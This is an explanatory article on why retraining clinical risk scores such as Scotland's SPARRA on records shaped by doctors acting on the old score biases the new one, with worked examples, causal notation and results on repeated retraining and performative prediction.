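# Why retraining a clinical risk score on data it has influenced can bias it

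## Risk scores that guide care, and why they are retrained

A clinical risk score, also called a prognostic model, is a formula or computer program that uses data doctors already hold to estimate a patient's probability of a future event, such as a stroke, a hospital admission or death. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat, test or watch more closely. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reported over 300 scores for cardiovascular disease and around 60 for breast cancer, and noted that most never get past development. Scores that reach clinics go out of date, and statisticians then fit replacements to newer records. But those records describe patients whose doctors could see the old score and act on it, which can bias the replacement.

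### How a score is built and used

Scotland's SPARRA score (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's probability of having an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. Scores run from 1 to 99, and a score of 40 means an estimated 40% chance of admission. The national agency Public Health Scotland calculates them every month for around 80% of the population. About one Scottish resident in 14 had at least one emergency admission in the year to March 2022, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024).

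Family doctors (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and plan extra care for people who seem likely to need it. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) mention in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* that GPs have in the past had incentives to review patients scoring between 40 and 60, in the hope of finding people not yet known to be at high risk. The GP and the patient decide together what happens next.

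To build such a score, analysts pick a past date. Using only records from before that date, they describe each patient by covariates (characteristics such as age, earlier admissions and prescriptions), then look up what happened to the patient afterwards. For SPARRA's fourth version, Liley and colleagues used three dates in 2016 and 2017. They looked back three years from each and counted an emergency admission or a death in the following year as the event. This gave them 12.8 million combinations of person and date, from 4.8 million people. An event followed in 9% of the combinations. Age and the time since the last emergency admission influenced the score most.

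The third version, which dates from 2012, uses logistic regression, the commonest method for scores of this kind:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the event, the x's are the covariates, and each coefficient b is the weight of one covariate. The intercept, b₀, sets the overall level. Fitting the score means choosing the b's whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes. Version 4 replaces this equation with a weighted combination of machine-learning models, most of them built from decision trees. Like the equation, it reproduces whatever relation between covariates and events the records contain, however that relation came about.

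Retraining a score changes its formula, while recalculating it only applies the existing formula to new data. Public Health Scotland recalculates version 3 every month with new patient data, but the coefficients have not changed since 2012.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that a practice has 1,000 patients and its GPs review everyone whose score exceeds some cutoff. A year later the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

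| | Emergency admission | No emergency admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flagged, here 45 of 90, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it left unflagged, here 855 of 910, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the event, here 45 of 100, or 45%. All three depend on the cutoff. A lower cutoff would flag more of the 90 patients who were admitted, but it would also lead to more reviews for people who would have stayed at home anyway.

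The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks patients, and does not depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Scottish data, version 3 had an AUROC of 0.781 and version 4 had 0.799. The difference is only 0.018, but the 50,000 people whom version 4 placed at highest risk included about 4,000 more who had an event than the 50,000 whom version 3 placed at highest risk.

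A risk score needs good calibration as well as good ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. Of the patients with a score of 20, about 20 in 100 should have the event. Halving every patient's score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make every estimate wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the score overestimates risk, that doctor will order many unnecessary biopsies.

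### Drift

Calibration is usually what fails as a score ages. Patients, treatments and diseases change over the years, and this change, called drift, would happen even if nobody used the score.

Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, as patients got older and more of them had had recent heart attacks, but actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 deaths for every one that occurred. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Between 2003 and 2012, models of acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also overestimated risk more and more while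 ranking patients about as well as before.

Some scores drift more slowly. The SPARRA team fitted a test model at a cutoff date in May 2014, applied it unchanged at five later dates up to May 2017, and found no significant loss of accuracy. GPs could see version 3 throughout that period, so the result does not show how accurate the test model would have been if they had lost access to version 3.

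Drift is the standard reason to retrain a risk score, and a good one. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) also cite improvements in statistical methods and developers' wish to add predictors or widen a score's scope. Some teams retrain on a schedule. The developers of QRISK, a British cardiovascular score, now do so every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

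A successful score can look as if it has drifted. If doctors treat the patients it flags, and the treatment works, fewer events follow than the score predicted. Anyone monitoring calibration will see overestimated risk, as with EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues call this "a particularly difficult topic", because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without the intervention.

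### Kinds of update

Analysts who find a score out of calibration do not have to start again. The mildest remedy is to change only the intercept, which moves every patient's estimate up or down together. Recalibration also changes the slope, that is, how widely the estimates spread. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* gives the formula:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × log(p_old / (1 − p_old))

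Analysts estimate a and b from recent records. If the old score were still perfectly calibrated, a would be 0 and b would be 1. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it corrects calibration without changing discrimination. Refitting re-estimates every coefficient, sometimes with new covariates added.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* shows these updates side by side, for a score that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. Some of its coefficients were:

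| | Original | New intercept | Recalibrated | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The new intercept roughly halves every patient's estimated odds of a complication. Recalibration multiplies all the covariates' coefficients by about 1.34. Refitting reverses the effect of open-chest surgery, which raised the estimated risk in the original score and now lowers it. Despite these changes, the AUROC barely improved.

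Milder updates than refitting are often enough. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that regular updating of any kind worked better than no updating, and that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, changing only the intercept worked almost as well as full recalibration.

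All of these methods, however, use recent outcomes without adjusting for the old score's effect on them. If care guided by the old score has prevented events, a new intercept will lower the estimates for everyone, including untreated patients. A refit can lower them specifically for the kinds of patient the old score flagged, because it can change each coefficient separately. Naive retraining means fitting a replacement to recent records as if the old score had not influenced them. Liley, Emerson and colleagues compare it to a health service that vaccinates widely against influenza because the risk is high, sees few cases the next year, and concludes that it can stop vaccinating.

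### Which risk a score estimates

Whether a retrained score is biased depends on which probability its users want. In a hypothetical group of 78-year-olds with heart failure, extra nurse visits would cut the chance of an emergency admission over the next year from 45% to 25%. Each figure is a risk under a stated treatment, meaning the probability of admission if a patient were given, or not given, the visits.

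Suppose that GPs who can't see the score arrange the visits for one in four of these patients. Then 40% of the group will have an admission. This is the risk without the score, meaning the probability of admission under usual care, which already includes some treatment. When GPs can see that these patients have high scores, they arrange the visits for three in four, and the risk with the score in use falls to 30%.

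A score fitted to records from before GPs had a score to use would estimate the risk at 40%, and one fitted to later records would estimate it at 30%. The 30% accurately describes the risk when GPs see a high score and respond to it, but it is misleading if a GP reads it as the risk to a patient whom nobody has yet decided to help.

The SPARRA developers state that the score should give the risk "under normal medical care", meaning care from GPs who have no such score. Version 3 came close to estimating that risk, because earlier versions had covered less than 30% of the population. Version 4 does not, because its training records come from years in which GPs could consult version 3. The developers add that version 3 is so widely available that they cannot observe how the health service would behave without it.

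### The exchange of 2019

The best-known name for this problem comes from a 2019 perspective article in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. In it, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the invented practice of 1,000 patients, for example, if extra care prevents 15 of the 45 admissions among flagged patients, the positive predictive value drops from 45% to 30% and the sensitivity from 50% to 40%. If it prevents 30 of them, the figures drop to 15% and 25%.

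Lenert and colleagues doubted that refitting was always the right response. They proposed modeling interventions and outcomes together, and closely monitoring the performance of every model in clinical use.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in the same journal that year. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed…*, they agreed about the problem but thought the proposed solution "not sufficient". Adding treatments to an ordinary regression does not reveal their effects, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst. Treated patients may well have more events than untreated ones, so a regression can make a useful treatment look useless or harmful. The problem gets harder when a patient's condition changes after the prediction, prompts a new treatment, and then changes again because of that treatment. Sperrin and colleagues wrote that standard regression cannot handle this and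 that analysts need the specialist methods of causal inference.

Sperrin and colleagues argue that a doctor deciding whether to act needs to know the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is the probability of the event if nobody intervenes. For the heart failure patients, that risk is 45%, compared with the 30% given by a naively retrained score and the 40% that the SPARRA developers want to estimate. On this view, even a first score can understate the danger, because it is fitted to records of usual care. Sperrin and colleagues warned that a score that ignores past treatment will class some high-risk patients as low-risk, and that updating a successful score makes this worse. After estimating the treatment-naïve risk, they would predict the risk under each available treatment so that doctors could compare the options.

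Both groups wanted surveillance, but Sperrin and colleagues worried that periodic updates leave a long gap between when a score begins to fail and when someone corrects it. They suggested models that update continuously, provided that these also use causal methods, because otherwise continuous updating would carry the effect of treatment into the score sooner.

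## How acting on a score biases the next one

Sperrin and colleagues had called for explicit causal reasoning about scores in use. Liley and colleagues later built a causal model of replacing a score that doctors have been acting on. Even a perfectly fitted replacement estimates patients' risk when doctors are acting on the first score, but doctors no longer see that score once the replacement arrives.

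### The causal model

Liley and colleagues sort the characteristics that affect a patient's risk into three groups, which they illustrate with an English score for emergency hospital admissions:

- Fixed covariates (xˢ) are part of the score, but doctors cannot change them. Age is one, and so is the time since the last emergency admission.
- Actionable covariates (xᵃ) are part of the score, and doctors can change them. The example is current medication.
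- Latent covariates (xˡ) affect the risk but are not part of the score. Doctors may still be able to change them, as with blood pressure.

An epoch is the period during which one version of a score is in use, here a year. In January, analysts calculate the scores and send them to GPs, who make any changes they think fit by the start of February. Emergency admissions from February to November count as events, and in December the analysts fit the next score. Epoch 0 is the year before any score exists.

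Two kinds of function connect these steps. The risk function, f, gives the probability of the event from the covariates' February values, after any intervention. The intervention functions, gᵃ and gˡ, describe how doctors respond to the score. Each takes the score and a covariate's January value and gives the February value. For example, a high score might lead a GP to reduce a dose (gᵃ) or to treat high blood pressure (gˡ).

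Analysts fit the first score, ρ₀, to the records of epoch 0, when nobody had a score to respond to. It estimates

ρ₀(xˢ, xᵃ) = E[ f(xˢ, xᵃ, Xˡ) ]

where E means the average, taken here over the latent covariates of patients who share the same recorded ones. In epoch 1, GPs see ρ₀ and respond before the outcomes occur. The analysts then fit ρ₁ to the January covariates and the admissions that followed, so it estimates

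ρ₁(xˢ, xᵃ) = E[ f(xˢ, gᵃ(ρ₀, xᵃ), gˡ(ρ₀, Xˡ)) ]

The function f is the same in both equations because the disease is as dangerous as before. The equations differ only in the doctors' response to the old score, which has become part of the relation between January covariates and later admissions.

### The do-operator

Liley and colleagues also state the result more briefly. The first score estimates E[Y | X], and the second estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]. Here X stands for the covariates in the score, and Y is 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not, so E[Y | X] is the probability of the event among patients with covariates X.

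Causal inference uses the do-operator, written do( ), to distinguish actions from observations. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that an ordinary conditional probability describes the outcomes we would find if a variable happened to have a certain value, while the do-operator describes those we would find if we set the variable to that value.

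Suppose patients who take a certain drug have many admissions. The drug may be causing them, or doctors may be prescribing it to the sickest patients. P(admission | drug) mixes the two explanations, whereas P(admission | do(drug)) is the admission rate if every patient were given the drug. *External Validity* (2015) describes how to calculate the second probability in a causal model by deleting the equation that normally determines the variable, setting the variable to the chosen value, and leaving every other equation unchanged. For the drug, this removes the effect of doctors' prescribing habits and keeps the drug's effect on the body.

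In the formula for the second score, the action is to calculate ρ₀(X) and give it to people who can intervene. The notation matters because ρ₀(X) adds no information to X. Calculating everyone's score without showing it to anyone would leave admissions unchanged. Showing the score to doctors opens a second causal path from the covariates to the outcome. A dangerous drug still raises the risk of admission directly, but it also raises the score, which may prompt a doctor to stop the drug. The second score estimates the combined effect of both paths, and once doctors see a score for every patient, nobody can observe the direct path alone.

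### A worked example

Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug, D, that increases the risk of emergency admission. Doctors who see high scores take patients off D, and a score retrained without accounting for this underestimates the drug's danger.

Each January, 1,000 patients are taking D. If they stay on it, 40% will have an emergency admission during the year, and if they stop, 20% will. Before the first score exists, no doctor stops D, so 400 patients have an admission and the first score gives patients on D a risk of 40%. Doctors act on any score above 30%, so once they see the first score, they stop D in 800 of the 1,000 patients. Of those 800, 160 have an admission, as do 80 of the 200 who stay on D, for a total of 240.

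The analysts now retrain the score using covariates from January, when all 1,000 patients were still taking D, and find that 24% of the patients recorded as on D had an admission. The second score gives the next 1,000 patients on D a risk of 24%. That is below the doctors' cutoff, so the doctors don't stop the drug, and admissions return to 400.

| | Before any score | First score in use | Second score in use |
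|---|---|---|---|
| Score for patients on D | none | 40% | 24% |
| Patients whose doctors stop D | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Patients who stay on D | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Emergency admissions | 400 | 240 | 400 |

Replacing the score has led to 160 more admissions than in the year before.

In a logistic regression, the change would appear in the coefficient for D. Suppose similar patients who don't take D have a 20% risk, and doctors don't intervene to lower it. In the first score, taking D multiplies the odds of admission by 2.67, a coefficient of 0.98. In the second, it multiplies them by only 1.26, and the coefficient drops to 0.23.

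The size of the underestimate is the product of two numbers, provided that the patients whom doctors treat are typical of the group:

underestimate = (extra share of patients treated because of the score) × (reduction in risk from treatment)

For drug D, this is 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 percentage points. For the heart failure patients, GPs arranged nurse visits for one in four without a score and three in four with one, so it is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 points. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the distortion with two similar quantities: how much more often patients receive an intervention after an alert, and how likely the intervention is to prevent the event.

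A good first score can therefore make the next one worse. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* that the closer a score is to the true risk, the more good it does while in use. That benefit widens the gap between the observed event rate and the risk without the score, so a naive update built on those records has a larger error.

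### What exactly is biased

Among patients recorded as on D, 24% did have an admission, so the second score is perfectly calibrated on its own records and the 24% figure is not a fitting mistake. If the analysts had tested the score on a random held-out part of those records, they would have found nothing wrong. Collecting more of the same data would only make the 24% estimate more precise.

The second score is an unbiased estimate of the risk when doctors use the first score, but a biased estimate of the risk without that score, which is 40%. It also fails to predict what happens once it is introduced, because doctors respond differently to a score of 24% than to one of 40%.

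SPARRA's version 4 has the same problem. According to Liley and colleagues, it would be correct if GPs kept version 3, acted on it first, and only then looked at version 4. The developers considered this impractical and proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. For drug D, the higher score would be 40%, and doctors would keep stopping the drug. Using the higher score slightly worsens calibration and discrimination.

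Drug D is an actionable covariate, but the bias can also affect covariates that no doctor can change. If GPs respond to the high scores of older patients by treating their blood pressure, older patients will have fewer admissions, and the next score will give less weight to age. Blood pressure is latent here, so nothing else in the records can explain the improvement.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a similar example from pregnancy care. The ASPRE score uses measurements from early pregnancy to estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Taking aspirin for the rest of the pregnancy lowers this risk, but aspirin carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors reserve it for women who are likely enough to need it. Because these women start aspirin after the measurements are taken, a naive refit would underestimate the risk that high-risk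 measurements indicate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even the original ASPRE score may have this flaw, since doctors may have given aspirin to some women in its training data whom they were already worried about. The researchers assume that this effect was minimal.

The bias can make patients look either safer or more at risk than they are. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction changes the outcome or the data it is about, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two clinical forms. A warning that a patient may return to hospital can prompt care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which may cause the death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this second case as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Retraining then makes such patients look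 even less likely to survive.

### Should a score simply predict risk under current care?

Someone might argue that 24% is not biased, because doctors do respond to risk and the score is meant to describe what happens to patients under current care.

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) list this quantity in *Prediction meets causal inference* among four that a model might predict. They call it the "ignore treatment" strategy, because analysts count events whether or not the patient started treatment along the way. Such a prediction holds for new patients only if doctors treat each kind of patient about as often as they did in the original data. Naive replacement breaks this condition, because doctors stopped D in 80% of patients when the first score was in use but stop it in none when they see the second.

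The second score would mislead even a hospital manager who used it only to plan beds, not to make treatment decisions. The manager would prepare for 240 admissions and receive 400. The forecast would have been right if the first score had stayed in use.

Perhaps the score should instead predict a patient's risk when doctors are using the score. In this example, no single score for patients on D would be accurate. If the score is above 30%, doctors act and the admission rate is 24%. If it is 30% or lower, they do nothing and the rate is 40%.

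A prediction can also be accurate under current care but a poor guide to changing that care. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model predicted low risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that made their risk low.

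The QRISK3 score, which British GPs use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the study, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later started treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues also see a problem with high scores. A high risk under current care may suggest more aggressive treatment, but the model doesn't predict what would happen under that treatment.

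The pneumonia case also shows a problem with using the risk without the score, which is the quantity that Liley, Haidar-Wehbe and their colleagues want to estimate. Usual care before any score already included intensive treatment for people with asthma, so their risk without the score reflects that treatment and is a dangerous guide to whether it can be taken away. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues have a narrower use in mind, in which a doctor looks at the risk under standard practice and decides whether to do something in addition. The risk without the score is a sensible starting point for that decision, although it does not show how much the extra treatment would help.

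An estimate of risk under current care is still useful where nobody will change treatment because of it. Van Geloven and colleagues give psychological support and care planning as examples. A replacement score can be used this way only if that care continues after the old score is replaced.

### Which assumptions matter

Liley and colleagues make ten assumptions, some of which are needed only for the mathematics of repeated retraining. They acknowledge that their model simplifies real care. For a single retraining, the most important assumption is that analysts do not observe the covariates again after doctors have changed them.

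This is realistic, because analysts normally use only covariates from before the prediction date. If they recorded medication again in February, they would find a 40% admission rate among the 200 patients still on D and a 20% rate among the 800 who had stopped. The bias would disappear, provided doctors had not chosen whom to take off the drug based on other risks. But recording medication again does not help with latent covariates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that an intervention may go unrecorded, and that even when a decision is recorded, it is hard to know how much the score influenced it.

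Analysts can't work out the true risk from the admission rate either. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that data collected while a score is in use do not, on their own, determine what the risk would be without it. An admission rate of 24% fits a true risk of 40% if doctors stopped D in 80% of patients, 30% if they stopped it in 60%, and 24% if they stopped it in nobody.

Retraining only on patients who had a score but received no treatment is also not enough. Doctors might have left 200 patients on D because they seemed robust, or because they were too ill to manage without it. In either case, their admission rate would not match the rate for all 1,000.

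The assumption that each epoch starts with fresh patients from the same population is less realistic, because health services follow the same people for years. Liley and colleagues argue that interventions may mostly redistribute limited resources, leaving the population as a whole about the same, or that their effects may have worn off by the next epoch. In a supplement, they consider the opposite case, in which the same patients continue and the changes last, and find that the same equations describe the successive scores.

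The first retraining still gives 24% for drug D in that case, but the consequences are milder. The 800 patients who stopped the drug are now on record as not taking it, and their risk stays at 20%. If nobody puts them back on D, admissions remain at 240 instead of returning to 400. The false reassurance applies to the 200 who still take D and to anyone who starts it later. SPARRA probably lies between the two cases. Its scores are recalculated monthly, so some changes that GPs made in response to earlier scores will already be in the covariates when analysts choose a retraining date.

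The size of the bias also depends on other assumptions. The table varies one feature of the drug D example at a time. In every case, the first score is in use and doctors stop D in 80% of patients.

| | Risk without the score | Second score | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Doctors would stop D in 25% of patients anyway | 35% | 24% | 11 points |
| Stopping D lowers the risk only to 30% | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
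| D has become less dangerous, with a 35% risk | 35% | 23% | 12 points |
| Analysts combine records from before and after the first score | 40% | 32% | 8 points |

The second row drops the assumption that covariates stay fixed in epoch 0. In practice, doctors treat people without waiting for a score, and only the extra treatment the score prompts contributes to the bias.

The third row concerns Liley and colleagues' assumption that a covariate has the same effect on risk whether a doctor changed it or it had that value all along. They say this may be unrealistic. For example, people who have just stopped D may not be as safe as people who never took it. The less stopping lowers their risk, the smaller the bias.

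The fourth row adds drift, which the model leaves out. The first score gives 40% and the analysts observe 23%, a difference of 17 points. Drift accounts for 5 of those points, and doctors stopping the drug accounts for the other 12. Liley and colleagues describe naive retraining as treating inaccuracy caused by acting on the score as if it were caused by drift. Here, retraining would be worse than leaving the score alone, because it would replace an estimate 5 points too high with one 12 points too low, and doctors would no longer stop the drug.

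In the last row, the analysts also use older records, contrary to the assumption that they fit each score only to the latest epoch. With 1,000 patients from each year, this halves the bias. However, older records contain more drift, and Liley and colleagues point out that analysts would struggle to separate drift from bias without observing the covariates more often.

The remaining assumptions matter less here. Liley and colleagues assume that doctors respond predictably and smoothly, so that a slightly higher score leads to a slightly larger intervention. The drug D example violates this assumption, because doctors act only above a cutoff and then stop the drug in some patients but not in others with the same score. The strict division of covariates is not essential either. A GP may treat blood pressure, which is latent, by prescribing a drug, which is actionable. The bias arises as long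 as doctors act on the score, their actions change the outcome, and the covariates used for retraining do not reflect those actions.

### When naive retraining is harmless

Naive retraining is safe when nobody acts on the score. In the model's notation, gᵃ(ρ, xᵃ) = xᵃ and gˡ(ρ, xˡ) = xˡ, so the equations for the first and second scores are identical. Liley and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE II, a later version of the heart surgery score. Surgeons can use it to tell patients what to expect without using it to recommend for or against an operation. If a hospital did use the score to decide who should have surgery, retraining could bias it.

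Retraining is also safe when doctors act but the score makes no difference to the outcome, because the treatment does not work or because they would have given it to the same patients anyway. However, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a score that does not change behaviour is generally not useful.

The score may also have a better effect, which is to change practice permanently. Doctors who learned from the first score that D is dangerous may keep stopping it in 80% of patients, whatever the second score shows. The 24% would then be a correct estimate of the risk under the new usual care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat lasting changes of this kind as a form of drift, which retraining ought to capture. The analysts would need to know that doctors would keep stopping D even if the scores fell.

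Sometimes the estimate is biased but the decision stays the same. In the two rows of the table where the second score is 32%, the doctors would still stop D because the score is above their 30% cutoff. The bias would change the decision for doctors who act only above 35%, or who have time to review only the patients with the highest scores.

Liley and colleagues allow one further exception, for a team that wants only accurate predictions and isn't trying to minimize events with the resources available. Such a team could naively retrain the score repeatedly until it correctly predicts patients' risk while the score is in use, but only if the successive scores converge.

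## What happens when a score is retrained again and again

The second score for drug D brought admissions back to 400 a year, and analysts who retrain annually will fit the third score to that year's records. Scores retrained this way may settle at one value or keep alternating between two, depending mainly on how sharply treatment changes with the score. Even if they settle, more patients can have the event than if the same resources were used differently.

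### Each score as a function of the last

Liley and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which patients, disease and doctors' habits stay the same from epoch to epoch and every score fits its records perfectly. Take a group of patients who share the same recorded covariates. If doctors respond to a score of z for this group, the next score will be

h(z) = E[ f(xˢ, gᵃ(z, xᵃ), gˡ(z, Xˡ)) ]

This is the earlier equation for ρ₁, with z in place of ρ₀. The same function h gives each score from the previous one, so ρ₁ = h(ρ₀), ρ₂ = h(ρ₁) and, in general, ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁).

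The function h always slopes downwards. A higher score prompts a larger intervention, which prevents more events and so lowers the next score. The derivative h′(z) is a sum with one term for each covariate that doctors can change. Each term multiplies the effect of the score on the covariate, which is negative, by the effect of the covariate on risk, which is positive.

A score that retraining leaves unchanged is a fixed point, written z₀ = h(z₀). On a graph of the new score against the old, fixed points lie where the curve h meets the diagonal on which the two scores are equal. Because h is a probability, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at a score of 0 and ends on or below it at a score of 1. The curve is continuous and falls while the diagonal rises, so they meet exactly once and there is only one fixed point.

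Successive scores fall on opposite sides of z₀, since a score above it leads to one below it, and vice versa. Every second score moves in a single direction, because applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one. If ρ₂ is lower than ρ₀, for example, then ρ₄ is no higher than ρ₂, and so on. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the even-numbered scores converge to a value, and so do the odd-numbered ones. If the two values are the same, the scores settle at z₀. Otherwise they end up alternating between the two.

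Theorem 1 of Liley and colleagues gives a condition for each outcome. The scores alternate if

h′(z₀) ≤ −1

unless the first score happens to equal z₀. A slope of −1 means that a score one point too high leads to a score one point too low. With a steeper slope, small errors grow at each retraining. (At exactly −1 the theorem is slightly too strong, because some curves with that slope do converge, very slowly.)

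The condition for settling uses four bounds, in which the sums run over the covariates:

- Σ(∂gᵃ/∂z)² ≤ k₁ and Σ E[(∂gˡ/∂z)²] ≤ k₂
- Σ(E|∂f/∂xᵃ|)² ≤ k₃ and Σ E[(∂f/∂xˡ)²] ≤ k₄

The bounds k₁ and k₂ limit how much doctors' interventions change when the score changes slightly. The other two limit how much the risk changes when the covariates do. If

√(k₁k₃) + √(k₂k₄) < 1

over a range of scores that the series enters and cannot leave, the gap between successive scores shrinks to zero. The bounds keep the slope of h between −1 and 0, so each retraining reduces the distance to the fixed point. Some series that break the bounds settle anyway.

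### Drug D, year after year

For patients on drug D, h is 24% if the score is above the doctors' 30% cutoff and 40% otherwise. The scores therefore alternate indefinitely between 40% and 24%, starting at 40%. Once the first score is introduced, annual admissions alternate between 240 and 400.

Theorem 1 does not cover this example, because the doctors' response is not smooth. At 30%, h jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other, so it has no fixed point. Suppose instead that the share of patients whose doctors stop D rises steadily from 0 to 80% over a range of scores:

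| Doctors' response builds up | Slope of h in that range | Successive scores |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, above 30% | none (a jump) | 40%, 24%, 40%, 24%, … |
| Between 25% and 35% | −1.6 | 40%, 24%, 40%, 24%, … |
| Between 20% and 40% | −0.8 | 40%, 24%, 37%, 27%, 35%, 28%, … |

Both gradual responses have a fixed point at about 31%, but only the scores in the last row approach it. Scores near the fixed point converge on it if the admission rate falls by less than one point for each point the score rises. The full response lowers the admission rate by 16 points, so it has to be spread over more than 16 points of the score to meet that condition. A guideline for doctors to act above a fixed cutoff concentrates the response around the cutoff, which makes the slope steeper.

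Liley and colleagues construct an example with a smooth response that still fails to settle. Doctors lower a single actionable covariate by log(1 + score), and the log-odds of the event are eight times the sum of the covariates. For patients whose covariates are both zero, this gives

h(x) = 1 / (1 + (1 + x)⁸)

The first five scores are 0.5 and then about 0.04, 0.43, 0.06 and 0.39. The fixed point is near 0.194, where the slope is about −1.05, just past the limit. The swings shrink until the scores alternate between about 0.33 and 0.09, and then stay that size. Analysts who saw only the first five scores might expect the swings to die away.

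The doctors in this example never change the covariate by much, but the multiplier of eight causes trouble by making the risk very sensitive to small changes. With a multiplier of one, the function becomes 1/(2 + x), and the scores run 0.50, 0.40, 0.42, 0.41 and then settle.

Because h depends on the covariates, a score can settle for some patients and swing for others. Liley and colleagues map this for an intervention that lowers the covariate in patients scoring above 50% and lets it rise in those scoring below, as if care were moved from the low-scoring group to the high-scoring one. The score converges within a few epochs for some combinations of covariates and never converges for others. An average over all patients could hide those swings.

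### Settling is not success

Suppose that a group of patients has a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, and that doctors treat a share of the group equal to the score. A score of 50%, for example, leads them to treat half. The next score is then

h(z) = 0.5 − 0.4z

The slope is −0.4, so the scores settle quickly: 50%, 30%, 38%, 35%, 36%. The stable score is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Doctors who see it treat 36% of patients, and 36% of all patients have the event. The score is perfectly calibrated, so further retraining will not change it.

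But 36% is neither the risk with treatment nor the risk without it, and a doctor who takes it for the untreated risk will underestimate that risk by 14 percentage points. The patients also do worse than under the original score of 50%. That score led doctors to treat half of them, and 30% had the event.

The stable score also leads to less treatment, which may save money or spare patients side effects, so that comparison is not quite fair. Liley and colleagues define the aim of a score as having the fewest events for a limited cost of intervention, and they give a counterexample in which the cost is equal, using two groups of the same size. As before, doctors lower a covariate by log(1 + score), but without the multiplier of eight. The cost is the average reduction in the covariate.

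| | Event rate, low-risk group | Event rate, high-risk group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Stable score | 23.0% | 62.6% | 42.8% |
| Scores of 0% and 100% | 26.9% | 57.6% | 42.3% |

The scores in the last row are false, since nobody in either group has a risk of 0% or 100%. They still prevent about five more events per 1,000 patients because they direct all the effort to the high-risk group, where the same amount of effort prevents more events. The gain is small, but it shows that retraining until the score settles doesn't always give the best result.

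The sensible remedy is to keep showing doctors true scores and change how they respond to them. Liley and colleagues prove that if a health service could freely choose both the score and the response, its problem would be the same as deciding directly which patients should get which treatment, with no need for a score. The one practical advantage they see in a score that has settled is that people will generally trust it more than one that keeps changing.

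### Performative stability and optimality

Machine-learning researchers study the same loop in a more general form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that arise when a model with coefficients θ is in use. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are, for instance by their squared error. They define two goals:

- A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_S), the data that arise while θ_S is in use.
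- A model θ_O is performatively optimal if its average loss on D(θ_O) is no higher than the loss any other model θ would have on its own data, D(θ).

Retraining a stable model produces the same model, so stability generalizes the fixed point z₀. Analysts can check for stability by comparing models on one set of records, but to check for optimality they would have to know what records would result from using each model, including models never used.

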